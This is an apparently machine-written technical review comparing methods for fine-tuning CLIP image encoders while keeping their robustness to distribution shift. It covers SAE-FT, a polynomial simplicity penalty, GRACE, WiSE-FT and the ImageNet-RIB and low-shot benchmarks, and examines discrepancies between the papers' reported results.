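SAE-FT keeps the autoencoder fixed during fine-tuning and uses it to control which changes the encoder may make. Let *s*⁰ and *s* be the activations before and after a change to the encoder, with Δ*r* = *r* − *r*⁰ and Δ*s* = *s* − *s*⁰. The first term is

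‖Δ*r* − *W*_dΔ*s*‖².

It is zero if the dictionary can fully account for the change in the features. Rearranging the expression inside the norm gives

(*r* − *W*_d*s*) − (*r*⁰ − *W*_d*s*⁰),

which is the change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The dictionary never describes a picture perfectly, and this term asks the encoder to leave the undescribed part alone.

The second term is the sum of |*s*ₖ| over all directions *k* that were inactive for the picture in the zero-shot model, divided by the size of the dictionary. Suppose that a picture of a fire engine activates "red paint" at 3 and "ladder" at 1 in the zero-shot model. The second term does not penalise fine-tuning that swaps these two values. But if fine-tuning activates the previously inactive direction "wheel" at 2, the term increases by 2/2,048. Exactly 16 directions are active for each picture, so a new direction also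 has to displace an old one. Together, the two terms push the model to adapt by changing how strongly it uses its existing features.

The measurements suggest that SAE-FT works as designed. It keeps more of the original directions than the squared penalty does, and it concentrates activation on fewer of them. The active directions also align more closely with the vector of the correct class. The average cosine similarity, weighted by activation, was 0.058 in the zero-shot model, 0.071 with the squared penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT.

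The effect on accuracy is much less clear. The SAE-FT paper compared its method with three penalties that need no autoencoder. Two penalise the squared or absolute change in the features. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 16 directions in which the zero-shot features vary most, and discourages changes outside those directions.

| Penalty | ImageNet | Four-set average |
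|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| Squared change | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| PCA | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The paper calls SAE-FT's gains over direct penalties marginal. Accuracy was practically the same with a dictionary of meaningful directions, a handful of PCA directions or no special directions, so the meaning of the directions probably has little to do with the result. Without further training, the encoders fine-tuned with the squared penalty and with SAE-FT both averaged 87.8% on four other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared with 86.7% for zero-shot CLIP.

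These penalties work only if they let the features change somewhat. The squared penalty scored about 3 points higher on ImageNet and 6 points higher under distribution shift than Kumar and colleagues' linear probe, which left the same encoder unchanged. However, the probe started from a randomly initialised final layer, which may account for part of the gap.

SAE-FT requires little extra computation. Storing the features of ImageNet's training images took 56 minutes on one GPU, and training the autoencoder took another 14. Each epoch of fine-tuning took about 1 hour and 47 minutes, roughly the same as without the penalty. The main extra requirement is memory for the frozen copy of the encoder, which the squared penalty also needs.

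SAE-FT's accuracy depends heavily on the design of the autoencoder, however. The four-set average fell to 62.2% with 8 active directions and 60.7% with 32, instead of 16. It was 62.2% when the dictionary was halved and 62.4% when it was doubled. Adjusting the strength of the penalties for each new autoencoder might have recovered some of the loss, but the team did not do this. The squared penalty has only one number to set, and it scored just 0.1 points lower than the best version of SAE-FT. The best argument for SAE-FT on ImageNet is that the dictionary lets researchers see what fine-tuning changed.

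### A penalty on complicated behaviour

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* penalises the fine-tuned model for behaving in complicated ways between training images, on the theory that simpler functions generalise better. The penalty makes no reference to the pretrained model.

The method takes two training pictures and blends them pixel by pixel, with a share *t* of one and 1 − *t* of the other. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the model's predicted probabilities trace out curves. The method fits each curve with a polynomial

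*P*(*t*) = Σ *c*ₖ*T*ₖ(2*t* − 1),

where *T*ₖ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree *k*, one of a standard family that makes such fits numerically stable. The *effective degree* is then

Σ *k* · |*c*ₖ|.

Suppose the blend goes from a lemon to a tennis ball, and let *u* = 2*t* − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. If the probability of "lemon" falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, it equals 0.5 − 0.5*u*, and the effective degree is 0.5. If it instead stays high at first and then drops quickly near the middle, it might follow the curve 0.5 − 0.75*u* + 0.25*u*³. In Chebyshev form, this curve has coefficients of −0.5625 for *k* = 1 and 0.0625 for *k* = 3, so its effective degree is 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. The penalty favours the straight line because its effective degree is lower.

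For CLIP, the method fits a polynomial of degree 3 or lower to four points on each curve. Before fitting, it replaces the model's outputs at the two ends with the correct labels and uses PCA to reduce the 1,000 class probabilities to three numbers. The penalty is the average effective degree over 256 image pairs in each batch.

With ViT-B/16, averaged over three runs, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and average accuracy on the five usual shifted sets from 53.7% to 55.3%. Gains on the shifted sets ranged from 0.6 points on ObjectNet to 3.2 on ImageNet-A. These improvements are much larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.14 points or less for the five-set averages.

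They still leave the model well behind the methods that limit change. Its four-set average was 56.4%, about 3 points below zero-shot CLIP. The penalty makes a better classifier but recovers only part of what fine-tuning loses. When it is combined with weight averaging, the paper reports a better balance of ImageNet and shifted accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning at every mixing coefficient tried. But the CLIP experiments don't include a comparison with mixup, an established method that also trains on blended images, so it is unclear how much the polynomial itself contributes.

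The paper also warns that the penalty may fail when the simplest feature is the wrong one. A spurious background could be such a feature.

### Flatter regions and resistance to attack

GRACE, the method of Chopra and colleagues, combines three restrictions to make a model resist both natural shifts and adversarial attacks.

The first limits how the weights can change. GRACE freezes each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ and trains only a correction, so that *W* = *W*₀ + *BA*, where *B* has few columns and *A* has few rows. This common technique, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), confines the correction to a small number of directions.

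The second restriction penalises *curvature*, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. At each training step, GRACE searches for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on attacked pictures, then trains the model to do well even with that change. The search allows larger changes in layers with higher estimated curvature, because reducing curvature there should help most.

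The third applies to the features. GRACE computes three vectors of length 1 for each picture: one from the original picture, one from an attacked version, and one from the model with disturbed weights. If *G* is the 3 × 3 table of their dot products, the penalty is √|det *G*|, the volume of the box that has the three vectors as edges. The volume is zero when the vectors are identical, as intended, but also whenever all three lie in one plane, even if they point in very different directions. This term alone therefore can't guarantee that an attack leaves the features unchanged.

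On ViT-B/16, GRACE scored 82.3% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 32.4% on attacked ones. The best competing defence, PMG-AFT, scored 33.6% under attack but only 68.5% on ordinary pictures, so GRACE loses far less accuracy on ordinary pictures for similar protection. Ordinary fine-tuning, TPGM and WiSE-FT all scored 0% under attack.

GRACE does little to improve robustness to natural shift. It averaged 55.1% across the four sets, compared with 54.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 61.9% for WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-A, it scored 19 points below the zero-shot model.

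Curvature measurements on the smaller ViT-B/32 also cast doubt on flatness as a remedy for natural shift. The highest curvature at the trained weights was 3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 3.3 for WiSE-FT and 1.6 for GRACE. GRACE had the flattest solution but the lowest four-set average, at 45.8%. WiSE-FT averaged 50.2% against 47.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, although their curvature was almost the same. Distance from the pretrained weights does not explain the difference between the GRACE and WiSE-FT averages either, since both methods had moved almost equally far.

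### The same method in different papers

So far, each comparison has used scores from a single paper. The SAE-FT paper and Chopra and colleagues both report results for ViT-B/16 on the same four shifted sets, so their scores should agree for the methods they share. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then the average over the four shifted sets.

| | SAE-FT paper | Chopra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
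| Zero-shot | 68.3% / 59.5% | 68.4% / 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% / 59.1% | 81.3% / 54.5% |
| FLYP | 82.6% / 60.6% | 82.6% / 60.5% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% / 64.4% | 82.5% / 61.9% |

The two papers' zero-shot and FLYP rows are almost identical, so they must have used much the same images, class names and scoring. But their results under shift differ by nearly 5 points for ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.5 for WiSE-FT.

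These gaps change how good a new method looks. FLYP scores nearly the same in both papers, but appears to improve on ordinary fine-tuning by 1.5 points in one and 6 points in the other.

Results from two more papers help to show which figure for ordinary fine-tuning is unusual.

| Ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Four-set average |
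|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% | 48.1% |
| Chopra and colleagues | 81.3% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 45.1% | 36.6% | 54.5% |
| Simplicity-penalty paper | 81.4% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| SAE-FT paper | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 44.5% | 59.1% |

ImageNet accuracy varies by only 0.4 points in this table, while the four-set average varies by 11. Kumar and colleagues' scores are low because they started from a random final layer. The second and third rows are nearly identical. The simplicity-penalty experiments followed Wortsman and colleagues' procedure, with a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵, and reproduced their ordinary fine-tuning results on all five shifted sets to within about 0.1 points.

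The bottom row remains the outlier. The SAE-FT paper copied it from the StarFT paper, together with the scores for FLYP, CAR-FT and CaRot. The WiSE-FT scores in the table come from Wortsman and colleagues, so the table compares an averaged model with a fine-tuned model that was not used to make it. Wortsman and colleagues' own fine-tuned ViT-B/16 averaged 53.8% on the five sets. To match that average, the model in the bottom row would have to score about 32% on ObjectNet, far below the 50% in the simplicity-penalty experiments. Weight averaging seems to add about 5 points to ordinary fine-tuning in the copied table, but it added 9 in Wortsman and colleagues' own experiment.

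The high scores in the bottom row most likely come from a lower learning rate, which can preserve accuracy under shift with little effect on ImageNet accuracy. The pattern of differences from Chopra and colleagues' scores fits this explanation. The bottom row is only about 1 point higher on ImageNetV2, but about 6 points higher on ImageNet-R and 8 on ImageNet-A, two of the sets where fine-tuning usually reduces accuracy most. This is an inference, because the SAE-FT paper gives a learning rate for its own runs (10⁻⁵) but not for the copied ones.

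The mixing coefficient, α, probably explains much of the gap for WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues reported the copied ImageNet score of 81.7% at α = 0.5. Chopra and colleagues do not state their α, but their model is 0.8 points more accurate on ImageNet and less accurate under shift, as expected if their α favoured the fine-tuned model more. Goyal and colleagues also got 82.5% on ImageNet from weight averaging when they chose α by ImageNet accuracy.

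The coefficient α may even vary within one paper. In Chopra and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size, and WiSE-FT moved them by 8%. An averaged model's distance from the pretrained weights is α times the fine-tuned model's distance, so α was about 0.2 if both figures refer to the same fine-tuned model. The WiSE-FT model was almost 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model. With ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests a much higher α.

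### Leading methods beside the noise

In the SAE-FT paper's main table, SAE-FT averages 64.6% on the four sets, and WiSE-FT and StarFT average 64.4%. WiSE-FT's results differ between papers by more than ten times that 0.2-point lead, and the results for ordinary fine-tuning differ by even more. The table also gives CaRot an average of 63.7%, but its four listed scores average 63.4%, a discrepancy larger than SAE-FT's lead.

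SAE-FT's lead is about as large as the variation between training runs. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for its average score and 0.4 for its ImageNet-A score. The copied scores come without standard deviations. Repeated runs measure only the effect of chance within one procedure, not how a method would do with another team's learning rate.

The limited number of test images adds uncertainty. Suppose two equally good models differ on one image in ten, with one right and the other wrong. The difference between their scores on *n* images then has a standard error of about √(0.1/*n*), or 0.37 points for ImageNet-A's 7,500 images. For the four-set average, the standard error is about 0.13 points, so a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

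Tuning is another problem. The SAE-FT paper describes a search for the strength of its penalties but names no separate validation data, and it reports the results of its searches on the shifted test sets. The overall strength seems to have mattered little. Raising it from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised the four-set average from 64.3% to 64.7%, and the chosen value of 70 did not have the highest average. The design of the autoencoder mattered much more, and the chosen design was the best of the five on every test set. Chopra and colleagues chose their settings on held-out data from the reference distribution, which gives less of an advantage on the shifted sets.

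Papers also differ in what they average. Chopra and colleagues' headline figure for shifted data leaves out ImageNet-A and gives half the weight to eight datasets whose classes differ from ImageNet's, such as flowers and satellite images. GRACE is 3.5 points better than zero-shot ViT-B/16 by this measure, but 4.4 points worse by the four-set average. Oddly, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ViT-B/16's average on the eight datasets by 6.6 points but lowered ViT-B/32's by 2.1, and the paper doesn't explain why.

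How a model is scored can make an even larger difference. Kira reports zero-shot accuracy of 67.7% on ImageNet and 61.4% on ImageNetV2 for a base-sized CLIP model, within a point of the other papers' figures for ViT-B/16. But the model scores only 56.8% on ImageNet-R and 30.6% on ImageNet-A, about 20 points below theirs. These are the two sets with only 200 classes, and the model probably scored lower because it had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

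Comparisons are more reliable when one team trains all the models. The SAE-FT paper includes such a comparison using the base-sized SigLIP 2, a newer encoder than CLIP.

| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Four-set average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8% | 60.5% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 84.8% | 72.8% |
| SAE-FT | 85.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this model's accuracy under shift by 11 points, while both robust methods left it higher than before fine-tuning. With the best setting found for each, SAE-FT beat WiSE-FT by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 0.2 under shift. The test did not include the squared penalty, which had come closest to SAE-FT on CLIP.

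## Fine-tuning on data other than ImageNet

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and zero-shot CLIP classifies about three quarters of its test images correctly. Many people fine-tune on only a few thousand images, or on images that CLIP recognises poorly. In these cases, fine-tuning can do far more damage than it does on ImageNet, and the usual mixing coefficient of 0.5 is sometimes a bad choice.

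### ImageNet-RIB

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, used the shifted test sets as training sets. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (for "robustness inheritance benchmark"), has eight sets: the usual five, the artificially corrupted ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, which software made from ImageNet's validation photographs. They fine-tune a model on one set, test it on the other seven, and repeat until each set has served once for training. (ObjectNet's licence restricts training on it, which they acknowledge.)

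Let *f*₀ be the model before this fine-tuning and *f*ᵢ the model fine-tuned on set *i*. With *n* sets, the robustness improvement is

RIᵢ = 1/(*n* − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ [ accⱼ(*f*ᵢ) − accⱼ(*f*₀) ],

where accⱼ is accuracy on set *j*. Each term is the relative robustness on one set. If a benchmark had three sets, and fine-tuning on drawings changed accuracy by −6 points on photographs and +2 on cartoons, RI for drawings would be −2. The average of RI over all the training sets is the mean robustness improvement, or mRI.

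The table gives mRI for ViT-B/16 models. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for the earlier task. The starting averages are calculated from the scores on each set.

| Pretraining data | Average before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear probe | EWC | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 42.7% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
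| Full ImageNet | 50.1% | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Full ImageNet, stronger augmentation | 57.8% | −5.5 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −12.7 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −12.5 | −21.6 |

The two CLIP models had the highest averages before fine-tuning but fell to about 23% afterward, while the model pretrained only on ImageNet ended at 44%. WiSE-FT improved all three ImageNet-pretrained models but recovered only about half of CLIP's drop.

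Every model in the table, including CLIP, had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet's training photographs so that all of them would share a final layer for the same 1,000 classes. OpenAI's CLIP therefore started at 85.3% on ImageNet and 65.9% on ImageNet-R, whereas the zero-shot ViT-B/16 in the SAE-FT paper scored 68.3% and 77.7%. The benchmark measures a second round of fine-tuning, after the first had reduced CLIP's robustness. WiSE-FT also averages the new weights with those of the ImageNet-tuned model, not the zero-shot one.

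The eight sets also overlap. The cartoons, the drawings and ImageNet-C all come from the same validation photographs, so a model fine-tuned on one has already been trained on the subjects of the other two. This probably inflates some scores. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the third row on the plain validation photographs, its accuracy rose by 9.4 points on the cartoons but fell by 3.4 points on ImageNetV2. The overlap can't explain CLIP's losses, though, since it should make them look smaller.

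A bigger gap in the benchmark is that the main experiments train on every image in a set, leaving none to measure reference accuracy. Linear probing looks best for CLIP, but it also fitted its training images less closely. OpenAI's CLIP model reached 74.1% accuracy on its training sketches with a linear probe, 78.6% with WiSE-FT and 98.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. These training accuracies don't show how well each method would do on new sketches.

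### Does more pretraining data leave less robustness?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that, after fine-tuning on a small dataset, models pretrained on the largest datasets can be less robust than models pretrained on smaller ones. The table above is weak evidence for this, because the CLIP models differ from the others in training method as well as data. Training on the full ImageNet gave −0.1 or −5.5, depending on how the developers augmented and regularised the training.

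An appendix has a better comparison, which starts from models trained on images with text but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their final layer is built from the class names. The accuracies after fine-tuning are calculated from the average accuracies before it and the mRI.

| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | 38.6% | 31.3% | −7.3 |
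| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 42.6% | 18.8% | −23.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 48.7% | 15.7% | −33.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 53.5% | 16.1% | −37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | LAION-2B | 57.2% | 40.3% | −16.9 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 59.3% | 33.6% | −25.7 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 15.3% | 12.7% | −2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's CLIP data | 36.8% | 12.7% | −24.1 |

(The starting averages for LAION-100M and ConvNeXt may be two or three points too high. In both cases the listed ImageNet-Drawing score is identical to the ImageNetV2 score and far above those of similar models, which looks like a copying error.)

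The top three rows support the claim. The three models have the same encoder design, and the one with the least pretraining data ends up the most accurate by a wide margin. Fine-tuning on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car, gave a similar result. The LAION-100M model's average accuracy on the eight sets fell from 38.6% to 28.6%, while the LAION-2B model's fell from 48.7% to 4.8%.

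The ResNet-50 rows are less persuasive than they look. Hwang and colleagues count the YFCC model among those that stay robust, but it lost little accuracy because it had little to begin with, and it finished level with OpenAI's. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was pretrained on LAION-2B like the ViT-B/16 above it but lost less than half as much, which is evidence against a simple rule about dataset size. SigLIP 2, whose pretraining set of 10 billion images is the largest here, also kept twice the accuracy of the LAION-2B vision transformers.

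The case therefore rests mostly on one series of ViT-B/32 models. Hwang and colleagues downloaded these models rather than training them, so the models may differ in more than the number of images. In a 2023 study that Hwang and colleagues cite, Ramanujan and colleagues found that more pretraining data helped robustness after fine-tuning on data from WILDS, the collection that includes iWildCam. Large pretraining sets clearly don't guarantee robustness after fine-tuning, as the title of the benchmark paper states, but it is much less certain whether they cause the loss.

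### One learning rate for every model

For nearly all methods, Hwang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 for ten epochs. Using the same settings simplifies the comparison, but the comparison is fair only if they suit each model about equally well. The same learning rate can change one network slightly and badly damage another, because their weights and gradients differ in scale. Wortsman and colleagues had used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients.

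Some results suggest that the setting was too harsh for CLIP. In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. All the models had already trained on 1.28 million photographs of the same kind, so there was almost nothing new to adapt to. The model pretrained only on ImageNet gained 0.4 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's model lost 15.8 points there and 31.0 on ImageNet-R. Wortsman and colleagues had found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its ImageNetV2 accuracy, so the usual trade-off between reference and shifted data does not explain a loss this large on near-identical photographs.

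The LoRA results also suggest a problem. The ImageNet-tuned LAION-2B model lost 3.6 points with LoRA. The LAION-2B ViT-B/16 with its zero-shot final layer had an average accuracy of only about 1% after LoRA training, so training had failed.

Hwang and colleagues searched over the mixing coefficient in steps of 0.1 and found that the two CLIP models did best with only a tenth of the weight on the fine-tuned model (α = 0.1 in the notation used here, 0.9 in theirs). At that value the change was −1.6 points for OpenAI's model and −2.4 for LAION-2B, compared with −18.1 and −21.6 at α = 0.5. Because they chose the coefficient using the test results, these figures are not a fair estimate of what WiSE-FT achieves, but they do show that most of its poor result came from using α = 0.5 with a badly damaged fine-tuned model.

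Hwang and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They fine-tuned the LAION-2B model again at learning rates of 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.00005 for up to 25 epochs. Lower rates made the drop smaller, but it stayed well above the 5.5-point drop of the model pretrained on full ImageNet with stronger augmentation. Three random seeds gave nearly identical results. They also argue that overfitting doesn't explain the drop, because CLIP's accuracy on the shifted sets collapsed early, while it was still learning the new images more slowly than the ImageNet-pretrained model.

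Another appendix reports an experiment that held out a fifth of each training set and kept the epoch with the highest accuracy on that fifth. With this procedure, the LAION-2B model lost 40.4 points, slightly more than before. This is not surprising, since the procedure only chooses when to stop training, and accuracy on held-out reference images poorly predicts losses under distribution shift.

These checks make it unlikely that the learning rate alone explains the difference between CLIP and the other models. They don't cover the choice of optimiser, and the lower rates were tried on only one model. The benchmark is good evidence that CLIP is easier to damage than an ImageNet-pretrained network, but the 38-point figure is a poor guide to how much damage careful fine-tuning on a small dataset would do.

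### Camera traps and satellite images

The zero-shot model is a poor classifier on iWildCam and FMoW (Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images), which both involve geographic shifts. It is a good classifier on ImageNet, though fine-tuning can make it worse.

Wortsman and colleagues found that WiSE-FT helped on iWildCam and FMoW even though their zero-shot model scored below 30% on both. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) raised performance under distribution shift by 6.2 points on iWildCam and 3.5 on FMoW. Across these and four other shifts, it lowered performance on reference data by at most 0.3 points.

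*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports a much less favourable result. The FMoW scores are accuracy on the reference data and accuracy on the worst-scoring group of images in the shifted data. The iWildCam scores are F1, as before.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | FMoW, reference | FMoW, shifted | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.4 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
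| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.6 | 40.2 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 61.5 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 30.8 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 69.2 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 33.1 |
| FLYP | 68.6 | 40.1 | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| CaRot | 51.9 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 29.2 |
| CAR-FT | 68.4 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| StarFT | 68.4 | 41.0 | 50.1 | 37.1 |
| Squared penalty on the features | 69.2 | 42.8 | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 69.2 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |

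At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT appears to lose 8.6 points on iWildCam's reference data and 7.1 on FMoW's, instead of 0.3 or less. Part of the iWildCam loss is probably an artefact. The ordinary fine-tuning scores come from the StarFT paper, and the averaged models were most likely made from a different, weaker fine-tuned model. Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model itself, so if the search for the best α includes 1, the result can't be worse than that model on the score used to choose α. But the best α scores more than 2 points below ordinary fine-tuning on both iWildCam measures.

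Comparing the two WiSE-FT rows avoids this problem. Moving from the best α to 0.5 lowers the score on reference data by 6.2 points for iWildCam and 7.7 for FMoW, so the disagreement with Wortsman and colleagues remains. Their experiments used ViT-L/14@336px by default, a larger encoder that takes larger images. The training settings may differ too. Fine-tuning may have moved ViT-B/16's weights only a short way, in which case going halfway back to the original weights would undo too much of what the model had learned. The best values of α, 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW, are consistent with this. Neither paper tests the effects of the model and the training settings separately.

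A weak zero-shot model also makes averaging riskier in general. On FMoW, picking the zero-shot or fine-tuned model at random for each image would give about 44.5% accuracy on the reference data. The averaged model reaches 61.5%, so the weights are still compatible in the sense that Wortsman and colleagues require, but it is 7 points below the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet the two models are much closer in accuracy, so the averaged model needs a smaller gain over random choice to match the fine-tuned model.

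Other methods that hold a model close to its starting point have mixed results here. CaRot, whose teacher starts from zero-shot CLIP, does worst on FMoW, scoring 16.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning on reference data. The squared penalty on the features raised both FMoW scores but lowered the shifted score on iWildCam. SAE-FT, which lets the model reweight its existing features more freely, beat the squared penalty by 3.4 points on the shifted iWildCam images. The SAE-FT paper attributes this to a greater need for adaptation where the zero-shot model is weak. That is plausible, but SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs, and SAE-FT tied with the squared penalty on FMoW.

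Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned on six datasets of more everyday subjects than ImageNet's. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised reference accuracy on all six, for example from 81.9% to 84.6% on textures, from 80.7% to 83.2% on scenes and from 91.6% to 93.3% on Stanford Cars. It also added 1.7 and 2.1 points on two datasets collected to replicate CIFAR-10.

### When there are few labelled images

ImageNet-RIB suggests that fine-tuning on a small dataset is especially harmful to CLIP. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on LAION-2B on subsets of the ImageNet training set, and its accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets when the subsets were small. They report that changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not prevent this.

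In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues ran a similar experiment but got a different result. They fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on one, five or about 13 ImageNet photographs per class. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted sets, calculated from the differences they report.

| ImageNet photographs per class | LP-FT | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
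|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 58.2% |
| About 13 | 44.7% | 58.4% |

Zero-shot CLIP scored 57.4%, so WiSE-FT slightly improved on it even with only 1,000 training images. LP-FT did badly because it replaced the final layer that CLIP builds from class names with a random one, then had to learn 1,000 classes from one photograph each. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, training a new final layer before the rest of the network was safer, but with so few labels it is safer to keep CLIP's original final layer, which needs no labels.

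The iWildCam results are also inconsistent with a general collapse. Each cell gives average accuracy on the reference data, then on the shifted data. The SAE-FT paper uses F1 scores instead, so the two tables can't be compared directly.

| iWildCam training images | LP-FT | Greedy soup of 9 models | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 | 19.9% / 19.9% | 20.7% / 16.8% | 19.8% / 22.9% |
| 12,973 | 32.6% / 23.9% | 28.3% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 31.6% |
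| 25,931 | 37.1% / 29.8% | 31.3% / 25.1% | 41.7% / 35.4% |
| All | 49.9% / 33.9% | 42.4% / 35.1% | 53.2% / 44.9% |

Zero-shot CLIP scored about 16.8% on the shifted images, and no method scored lower, even with 1,370 training images spread over 182 classes. WiSE-FT had the best accuracy on the shifted images at every training set size, by 3 to 10 points. It also had the best reference accuracy with the two larger training sets.

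The training settings probably explain much of the difference from ImageNet-RIB. For CLIP on iWildCam, Singh and colleagues tried learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Their general policy was to use the lowest rate that fitted the training images almost completely and gave the best validation accuracy on reference data. They chose this policy because Wortsman and colleagues had shown that models with similar reference accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy under distribution shift.

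Singh and colleagues also tested these methods on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels. Most of the methods improved its robustness on ImageNet's shifted sets when few labels were available, but they often failed on iWildCam. With all of iWildCam's training images, WiSE-FT lowered the model's accuracy under distribution shift by 5.9 points. The transformer has no zero-shot final layer, so WiSE-FT averaged a linear probe with an LP-FT model.

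Their main conclusion is that only WiSE-FT with CLIP significantly improved robustness on all three of their datasets, whether labels were few or plentiful. "Significantly" means that accuracy under distribution shift was more than one standard deviation above the baseline line and higher than the ImageNet-pretrained transformer's. Any advantage from starting with CLIP is therefore attributed to WiSE-FT in this comparison.

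The third dataset is Camelyon17, the set of tissue images. Zero-shot CLIP is barely better than guessing there, with 51.6% on the shifted hospital against 50% for chance. With all the training images, α = 0.5 gave 70.6% and α = 1 gave 94.3%. Singh and colleagues chose α by validation accuracy on reference data and got 1, so the model they list as WiSE-FT on Camelyon17 is ordinary fine-tuned CLIP with no averaging. It still did better on the shifted hospital than LP-FT (87.7%) and the greedy soup (89.6%).
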